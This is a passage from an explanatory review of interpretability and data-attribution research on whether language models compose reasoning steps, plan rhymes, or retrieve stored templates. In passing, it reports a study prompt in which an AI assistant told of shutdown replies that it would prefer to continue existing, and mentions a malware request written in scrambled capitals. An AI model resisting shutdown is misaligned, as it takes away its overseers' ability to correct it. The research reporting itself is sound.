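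This is evidence against Chollet's claim that language models can't compose functions at all. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemma-2 adds two numbers and then applies a second function that it infers from the prompt. The result is weaker evidence against template retrieval, because addition and adding 1 are both familiar from training, and the circuit for detecting a shift is fixed. Ye and colleagues suggest testing whether puzzles in the training data helped the circuit form.

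The model did much worse when the second step depended on a condition. In base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48, and 25 + 16 is 43 instead of 41. But 60 + 16 is 76, as in ordinary arithmetic. Gemma-2 seems to do the ordinary sum first and then correct it, so it has to work out when a correction is needed. It correctly left the sum unchanged in 93 of 100 cases like 60 + 16. After 32 examples, it made the full correction in only 16 of 100 cases like 13 + 35 and 14 of 100 like 25 + 16. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can infer a simple shift but struggles to infer when to apply it.

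Base-8 arithmetic appears in textbooks, so this failure may also mean that the model had stored a procedure for it but the prompt didn't trigger it. Either way, Gemma-2 can assemble some short programs from familiar parts, but it is far from able to build whatever program the examples call for.

Chollet could reply that off-by-one addition lies between programs in a continuous store, so the model still retrieved it. But if every new combination counts as a point in the store, no success on an unfamiliar task could show that a model had done more than retrieve. His claim about composition is easier to test because it rules out particular results, including some that Ye and colleagues found.

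## Two-step reasoning inside production models

Language models might chain stored facts much as Gemma-2 chained addition and a shift. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could identify Texas and then Austin before producing a word, as a person would, or it could use a direct link between Dallas and Austin learned from text that mentions both. Both routes give the right answer, so researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to look for a representation of Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same method had revealed two parallel paths for 36 + 59 in that model.

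### How an attribution graph is made

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which begins with a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate the model's MLP layers. The transcoder uses features instead of single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Its training penalizes errors in reproducing the layers' outputs and having many features active at once. Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so one feature can replace a long chain of similar ones.

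The imitation is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with its transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add whatever the transcoder missed back in as error terms, which makes the imitation's output identical to the original's. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so that every head attends to the same positions as it did in the original run. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

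influence of s on t = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activity of feature s, and w(s → t) is the combined strength of the direct connections from s to t. The influences on t add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A program removes the features that contribute least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand, for example putting several Texas-related features together.

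The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers strengthen or suppress features in the original and check whether other features and the answer change as expected. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first. But after a change, the responses of the imitation and the original diverged increasingly over later layers, so the graphs are more reliable for nearby effects than for distant ones.

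### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin".

Suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The two parts of the question therefore have partly separate representations, which a single stored link from the whole sentence to "Austin" wouldn't explain.

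Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the middle step. They ran a second prompt about the state containing Oakland and identified the features that represented California. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku output "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". Replacing Texas with places that weren't US states also worked, but the replacement features had to be activated more strongly.

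The graph also contains positive connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Answer retrieval would produce connections like these, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much that step normally contributes, because researchers can push a feature far beyond its usual range.

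Both steps still retrieve facts, since Haiku must have learned that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But it uses the result of the first lookup as the input to the second, which is further evidence against Chollet's claim about function composition.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they say prove that a mechanism exists in some contexts but don't measure how common it is. Even in these cases, the explanation covers a small fraction of what the model does. We therefore can't infer from the Dallas result how often Haiku answers such questions in two steps.

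Error terms are one reason for failure, because they affect other features but are themselves unexplained. Haiku's largest transcoder has an average reconstruction error of about 22%. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked for malware in scrambled capital letters. Nearly everything the graph showed at those letters was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

Fixing attention causes a different problem, because the graph then records what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out how the head matched the second "Aunt" with the first, which is the main work of an induction head. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows that the model chose B because B was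 marked as correct, but not how the model recognised the correct answer. The method works in the Dallas case partly because attention isn't the most interesting part of that calculation. Researchers could also disagree about whether the graph is the only good description of the calculation.

### Unspoken steps in later Claude models

A newer method tests the middle step on more questions without relying on transcoders. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but hasn't. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts:

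J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

token scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W converts the result into a score for each token. This method, called the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, so researchers can list the words that an activation makes the model most likely to produce, now or later.

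On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions (for example, 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5) and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

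They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the middle concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is stronger evidence than the Dallas case that models often use a middle step, because it covers many questions and three models. In the remaining cases, the model might have used a shortcut, or the lens might have captured the concept poorly, since it assigns directions only to single tokens and many concepts take several.

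The "spider" direction could also contain some of the answer "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the middle concepts with swapping the answers. Swapping the middle concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the middle concept before it works out the answer. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49.

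In another experiment, the researchers made the same swap from France to China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China. In a larger test of 16 such functions on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures involved concepts that had appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. Where the swap works, several operations seem to use the same representation, so the model doesn't need a separate link from each description of France to each fact about it.

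Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of what an activation contains about the middle concept has little effect on the answer. Without using the lens, they derived a vector for each concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split this vector into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on 6% when they held the concept's lens directions fixed. A probe that finds "spider" in an activation could therefore be detecting mostly information that barely affects the answer.

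Sonnet 4.5 also depends on these directions more for some tasks than for others. When the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each token across a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also did much worse on a trivia test, on translation and on writing sonnets, but its results on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, which fits the idea that written steps can replace unspoken ones.

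The paper's title refers to a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), considers the comparison with that theory. The results on two-step questions don't depend on this comparison.

### Facts learned separately

All of these questions use well-known facts, so some training document may already connect the first part of a question to its answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) discuss earlier work by Yang and colleagues in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that models often fail two-step questions even when they can answer both steps separately. In a later study, they found that memorized answers could explain most, but not all, of the successes. Researchers can't easily check for memorization by searching the training data,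 because there is too much to filter reliably.

Balesni and colleagues therefore invented the facts. They generated 693 sets of three names. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about these facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243 sets, it contained only the separate facts.

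The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and did well on the new two-step questions when they could write out the middle step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the two models where the researchers could measure loss, it was about the same on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones, so these models didn't even give the right city a higher probability.

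This test is the strictest because it excludes two ways of succeeding without combining facts. The answer can't come from pretraining, since the people are fictional. The model also can't have learned to associate Russ with Showing by reading about both in one document. When the two facts did appear in the same training document or the same prompt, the models could combine them.

Models could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. No training document gave that answer, because Kevin's preference was made up. Balesni and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that language models can reason in two steps without writing out the intermediate step, and it is hard to see how answer retrieval could explain the result.

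Examples in a prompt can also lead a model to infer an unstated middle step. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-27B on pairs of items linked by a third that the prompt never mentioned. A prompt might pair landmarks with the capitals of the countries they are in. The model was highly accurate after 20 examples, and the paper presents evidence that it inferred the missing link first. But the underlying facts were real, so the result doesn't show that the model can combine facts it learned separately.

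### When the second step fails

A transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order, which could explain some of the failures. Suppose someone asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up his wife, Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon at layer 20, but the fact about his wife is stored at layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs. A model that writes "John Lennon" can start again from the first layer with his name as input and use the fact when it reaches layer 10.

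Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%, but it was at chance. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but accuracy on the two-step questions didn't improve. Training the model to represent the middle person at layer 10 didn't help either. Forcing the order also made the models worse at recalling single facts, so it isn't a perfect test, but the results suggest that something else is missing. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) investigates whether the steps follow the order of the layers at all.

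Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether two-step reasoning depends on having two-step statements in the training text. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the training text could also include two-step statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For a held-out group, it contained only single facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 124 million parameters.

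| Two-step statements in training | First group, one step | First group, two steps | Held-out group, one step | Held-out group, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Naming the person in the middle | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Not naming the person in the middle | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as data records | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

The models answered two-step questions only about people who had appeared in two-step statements, and only when some of those statements left out the person in the middle. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1% or 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. The 76% may overstate how often the models combined facts, because the training text for this group could have stated some of the answers.

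Small transformers can learn to chain facts if they train for long enough. Karmim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which this ability emerged through grokking but consistently failed on questions outside the training distribution. The network that grokked modular addition, by contrast, handled almost every held-out sum. One reason may be that the addition rule applies to all numbers in the same way, whereas each fact has to be stored where the second step can use it. If the training text mentions Hay's birthplace only next to Hay's name, training doesn't push the model to make it available in the later layers, where it is needed once the model has identified Hay as Russ's spouse.

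This would also explain why the question about Kevin works. The web contains many sentences that refer to Python indirectly, for example as the language someone learned at school, so the model has had practice in reaching facts about Python without seeing the word, but no such practice with Hay. The explanation is still speculative, because Karmim and colleagues studied only small models and invented text, and didn't test whether related facts appearing together in long natural documents could provide the same practice. The two-step failures that Balesni and colleagues found also involved facts learned through fine-tuning, which is not how a model learns most of its facts, and they warn that an artificial set-up can itself cause failures.

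If the explanation is right, chaining facts is a learned procedure of limited scope. It goes beyond answer retrieval, because a model can use it to reach answers that appeared nowhere in its training. Its scope is limited because the models in these experiments could recall both facts about Russ and Hay and still did no better than chance at combining them.

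## Planning ahead in rhymes and other text

Kambhampati describes a language model as reconstructing a completion word by word. A process that did only this wouldn't choose a later word first and then pick earlier words that lead to it. Rhyming couplets are a good test because the second line has to both make sense and rhyme with the first. Joshua Batson, who worked on the couplet experiments at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that such research makes it a scientific question whether models plan or are "just regurgitating information."

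### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised this line, writing about hunger and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then fed into features at the end of that line that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

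When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the last word. The graph for the word "like" shows that the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". The middle changed because a line ending in "habit" doesn't need the comparison.

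The researchers also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, trying each token position in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline.

Researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into the model on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", the "green" feature produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", and the "rabbit" feature produced a line about pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "delight", so a stored rhyme can't explain them, yet both lines lead sensibly to their last word. In another published example, the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

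The 70% result shows that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers force on it, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku chooses a word in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their transcoder may have missed such features in the others, or the model may not always plan.

### A causal definition of planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that reading a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several later numbers, although the task requires no plan. They therefore define latent planning, which takes place in the activations instead of in written text, by what a representation causes. After reading n tokens, the model must have a representation of a word or concept t that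 meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** It causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning.** It causes the model to output words before t that make t fit.

For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". That representation meets the first condition if removing it stops the model from later writing "Austin". It probably doesn't meet the second, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

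Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, choosing "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a".

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

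Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning before the verb in sentences like "there is 1 dog left". They use this to answer the possible objection that the model stores "an accountant" as one unit, since a stored unit is less plausible here. Some smaller models could compute the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so representing the coming word is not enough for a model to adapt the sentence to it.

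The same models planned much less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen tested them on 985 first lines written by another language model, to avoid couplets the models had memorized. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. In their circuits, features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, the models attended back to that position and retrieved the sound.

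When the researchers replaced the sound features with those of another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the new rhyme, then let the model finish each one while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the words in the middle had done little to prepare for the ending.

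The largest model sometimes planned a short phrase. For example, a feature promoting "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of children's stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### Two tests of whether a line prepares for its rhyme

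Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much stronger conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism. To change a model's rhyme, they added a vector to the residual stream at a single token near the end of the first line:

v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

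Steering worked on all the models, though less well on those that were poor at rhyming. It also changed the middle of the line. Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. Even with no first line to rhyme with, all the models produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have pointed towards the rhyme. They did so about as often for lines written under steering as for ordinary lines.

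They found a similar effect in question answering. Steering a model at the question mark from a noun such as "eye" towards one such as "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often. This held for all 23 models, including ones far smaller than the Qwen-3 model that chose articles reliably in Hanna and Ameisen's test. The two results are compatible because steering can shift a model's preference between articles even if the model doesn't usually get the harder one right.

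The disagreement about couplets may also come from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line points towards its rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it does so strongly enough to help a model already under pressure to use that rhyme. A weak tendency would pass only the first test.

In most of the models Maar and colleagues tested, steering worked on the last word of the first line but had little effect at the newline. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed a pronounced effect at the newline. Steering the last word is weaker evidence of planning because it is much like changing that word in the prompt, and an improvising model would also find a rhyme for the new word.

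### Models that encode the rhyme without using it

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared what models encode at the newline with what they use. Linear probes were trained to predict the second line's last word from activations either at the newline or at the second line's first word. If the information only built up as the model wrote, the later probe should be at least as accurate. In Gemma-3, the newline probe was more accurate, and its largest advantage at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also showed a clear advantage, but most of the smaller ones didn't.

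They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position, across all layers, from one run into the other. The table shows how often the model's new line rhymed with the word from the other prompt.

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 53% | 2% |
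| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model relied on the newline. In that model, patching the rhyme word at a single layer worked well in early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work around the same layer, and at layer 33 it worked 63% of the time. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the newline. Changing only what these heads carried produced the other rhyme 57% of the time.

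These results come from five pairs of prompts, and the patching measured only the final rhyme, not whether the rest of the line led up to it. The newline might encode a rhyming sound instead of a chosen word like Haiku's "rabbit". Still, the models differed greatly, which shows that a probe can find a future rhyme in a place the model doesn't use.

Size alone doesn't explain the contrast, because the Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters doesn't rely on the newline. A transformer can look back at "fright" whenever it needs a rhyme, so it has little need to store one at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models might also learn to plan late or not at all because, in ordinary training, they always predict the next word of a text that someone else has written. If that text says "an accountant", the model gets the correct "an" as input even if it would have written "a", so failing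 to plan does little harm to its later predictions. Reinforcement learning on the model's own text might create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Improvisation in small models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the researchers found no planning. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion ("had to grab it").

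On programming tasks, the same model sometimes met their criteria for planning. When asked to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it had to write the index 1 near the end of a command. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the 1 never appeared. This looks like backward planning, although "1" is so common in code that the feature might also have another role.

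Early reports that small models share Haiku's planning site were wrong. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first claimed to have replicated the finding in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A July 2026 correction explained that the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, and had no effect at the newline.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) then tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters more thoroughly. A word injected at the newline became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. Replacing the whole residual stream at the newline with one from a poem that had a different rhyme produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Haiku result applies but does not refute it. These results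 also don't conflict with the weak backward planning that Maar and colleagues found in small models, since their steering mostly worked on the rhyme word.

### One word ahead, and planning with several goals

The couplet result is compatible with a good deal of retrieval. Rhyming pairs such as "light" and "night" are very common, so a model may recall its candidates. But retrieving rhymes doesn't explain why Haiku dropped its comparison when researchers suppressed "rabbit", or how it wrote a sensible line leading to "green". A supporter of template retrieval could say that the model has learned to choose an ending and write towards it, but the model would have had to infer this procedure, because a finished couplet doesn't show the order in which its writer chose the words.

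The look-ahead in these experiments is also shallow: the model anticipates one word or sound, usually less than a line away, and there is no sign of a sequence of intermediate goals. Having two candidate words active at once does not show that the model compared them. It might have considered a line ending in "rabbit" and one ending in "habit" and picked the better, or it might just have used the word with the stronger association.

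Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims: that a model represents a possible future, that it computes its way through that future, and that the result guides its choice. Haiku's couplets are evidence for the first and third, but not for a search through alternatives. In a symbolic task, Sion also looked for the paths that a model did not choose. A probe of the model's activations identified them correctly in 2% of paired cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion doesn't conclude that the model represented no alternatives, because a probe can fail for other reasons.

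Planning in Kambhampati's field is harder because goals can interfere with one another, so a planner has to work out how achieving one affects the others. Suppose that in Blocksworld, block C is on A, B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the planner starts by putting B on C, A is left at the bottom of the stack. If it moves C aside and puts A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. The correct order is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B.

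Couplets rarely present this difficulty, because many lines can end in "rabbit" and a model can usually adjust the remaining words after an awkward early one. Maar and colleagues accept that Kambhampati's argument from constant time per token applies to implicit planning, but they think simple heuristics are enough for rhyming, much as people plan a few words ahead when they speak. Kambhampati could therefore accept the "rabbit" result and still deny that language models can solve Blocksworld without writing out their reasoning.

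## Which training documents a model's reasoning depends on

All these experiments examine a network after training. If a model retrieves stored answers, each answer should also depend on a few training documents. The obvious test is to delete documents, retrain the model and ask the same question again, but doing this for every document would take far too much computation.

Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, use a single trained model to estimate how its outputs would change if a document were added to or removed from its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

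### The influence formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise J, the average loss over N documents. At a minimum, the gradient of J is zero. If one document d gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves to a point where

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(d) = 0

Here L(d) is the loss on d. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the weights move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Now let f be the log-probability the model gives to a particular answer. Adding one more copy of d corresponds to ε = 1/N, so the estimated change in f is

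influence = −(1/N) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The query gradient, ∇f, is the direction of weight change that raises the answer's probability fastest. The document gradient, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on d pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian shrinks this push in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, and enlarges it where the loss would barely change. The score is positive if the resulting change makes the answer more likely.

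Suppose a toy model has one weight and is trained on ten documents, each containing one number. If the loss is half the squared error, the trained weight is the average of those numbers, which we can set at 5. For a new document containing 16, the gradient is 5 − 16 = −11 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that the weight will rise by 11/10 = 1.1. Retraining on all eleven documents would give 66/11 = 6, a rise of 1. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula extrapolates in a straight line.

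A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the document would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 35 billion weights would need more than 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about three million numbers.

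The formula also assumes that training ends at a unique minimum, which it doesn't in practice. The scores therefore estimate only how the finished model would change if it fitted the document slightly better while its weights and other predictions stayed close to what they are. Grosse and colleagues expect the scores to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations such as grokking. This is a serious limitation for questions about learned algorithms, because a document might matter mainly for helping an algorithm form early in training, and a score calculated at the end might hardly reflect that.

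They also scored only the MLP weights and treated attention as fixed, so their results can't trace mechanisms such as induction heads.

### Many documents, each with a small effect

Grosse and colleagues scored the influence of at least 10 million 512-token sequences for most of their prompts. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. But in their largest model, no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight prompts they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that typical answers don't come from memorizing a handful of documents.

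The influential documents also changed with model size. One prompt told an AI assistant that it was about to be shut down, and the assistant replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences, including one about a struggling Israeli government, mostly just shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the top sequence came from a science-fiction novel in which the crew of a spaceship is about to leave the computer Hal behind.

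One finding favours the retrieval view. A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A sentence that names George Washington and then calls him the first president would therefore do little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was", whereas someone who understood the fact could use it in either direction.

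### Facts and procedures in two Command R models

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare recall with reasoning in two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 and 35 billion parameters and the same pretraining data. They scored 5 million documents sampled from the whole of pretraining. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 mathematics questions for which it wrote out its steps. Half the mathematics questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. The rest were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one.

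A document that made the answer to one mathematics question more likely tended to do the same for other questions of that type. This was true for three of the four combinations of model and task, and the correlation was strongest for slope questions in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Since questions of one type also look alike, the researchers repeated the experiment with control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation either. The correlation between mathematics questions seemed to come mostly from the procedure and partly from how the steps were formatted.

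To compare answers of different lengths, the researchers divided each influence score by the answer's information content, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the whole answer. By this measure, individual documents usually influenced the mathematics answers less than the factual ones, and their influence varied less across the mathematics questions.

They then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for the answer and found it for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For the mathematics questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%, although the paper also reports two such cases in the smaller model, which would be 5% of the 40 questions. In both cases the steps were in separate documents.

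The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method. A formula or program for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common among the top documents as in the pretraining data, and other code was about twice as common. Code was also over-represented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so it doesn't always help.

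Unexpectedly, in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total positive influence for mathematics than for facts. If reasoning draws on a wider range of documents than recall does, its influence should be spread more evenly. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also suspect noise, because the top document for the mathematics question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it. The result makes it less clear that the models rely on more documents when they reason, but it doesn't affect the finding that questions of the same type share influential documents.

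### Which versions of the retrieval view this tests

Ruis and colleagues discuss the possibility that the models get their mathematics answers from rare documents missing from their sample, which would reverse their conclusion. The sample's 5 million documents are a small part of the pretraining data. They consider this explanation unlikely because the influential documents were clearly relevant, questions of the same type shared them, and the control questions didn't show the same pattern. These points show that procedural documents matter, but a missing document could also have a large influence.

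A better reply is that some answers were in the sample but didn't rank highly. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found the result of one of the steps in documents outside the top 500. A similar search for the slope questions and linear equations found only three steps, so this reply applies mainly to the sums.

The evidence on whether models interpolate between examples is mixed. If they do, the documents that most influence an answer should contain numbers similar to those in the question. Many of these documents did for slopes and linear equations, while for the two-step sums they often contained much larger or smaller numbers. But the same documents influenced questions with different numbers, which would be surprising if a model answered each question from its nearest neighbours.

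The template-retrieval view predicts almost everything Ruis and colleagues found. Their results justify calling the models' approach "unlike retrieval" only in the sense that the models don't retrieve stored answers; the models could still be retrieving stored procedures. To distinguish a template from a learned algorithm, researchers would need a task that a model can do even though no training document demonstrates it.

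### Whether the scores find the right documents

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions don't work in most settings. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then prompted it to give a harmful answer. Three ways of calculating influence ranked a harmful example first in at most 7.3% of cases, while comparing the model's internal representations of the examples did so in 97.7%. On simple mathematics questions, however, the example with the highest influence score was of the right type at least 94% of the time.

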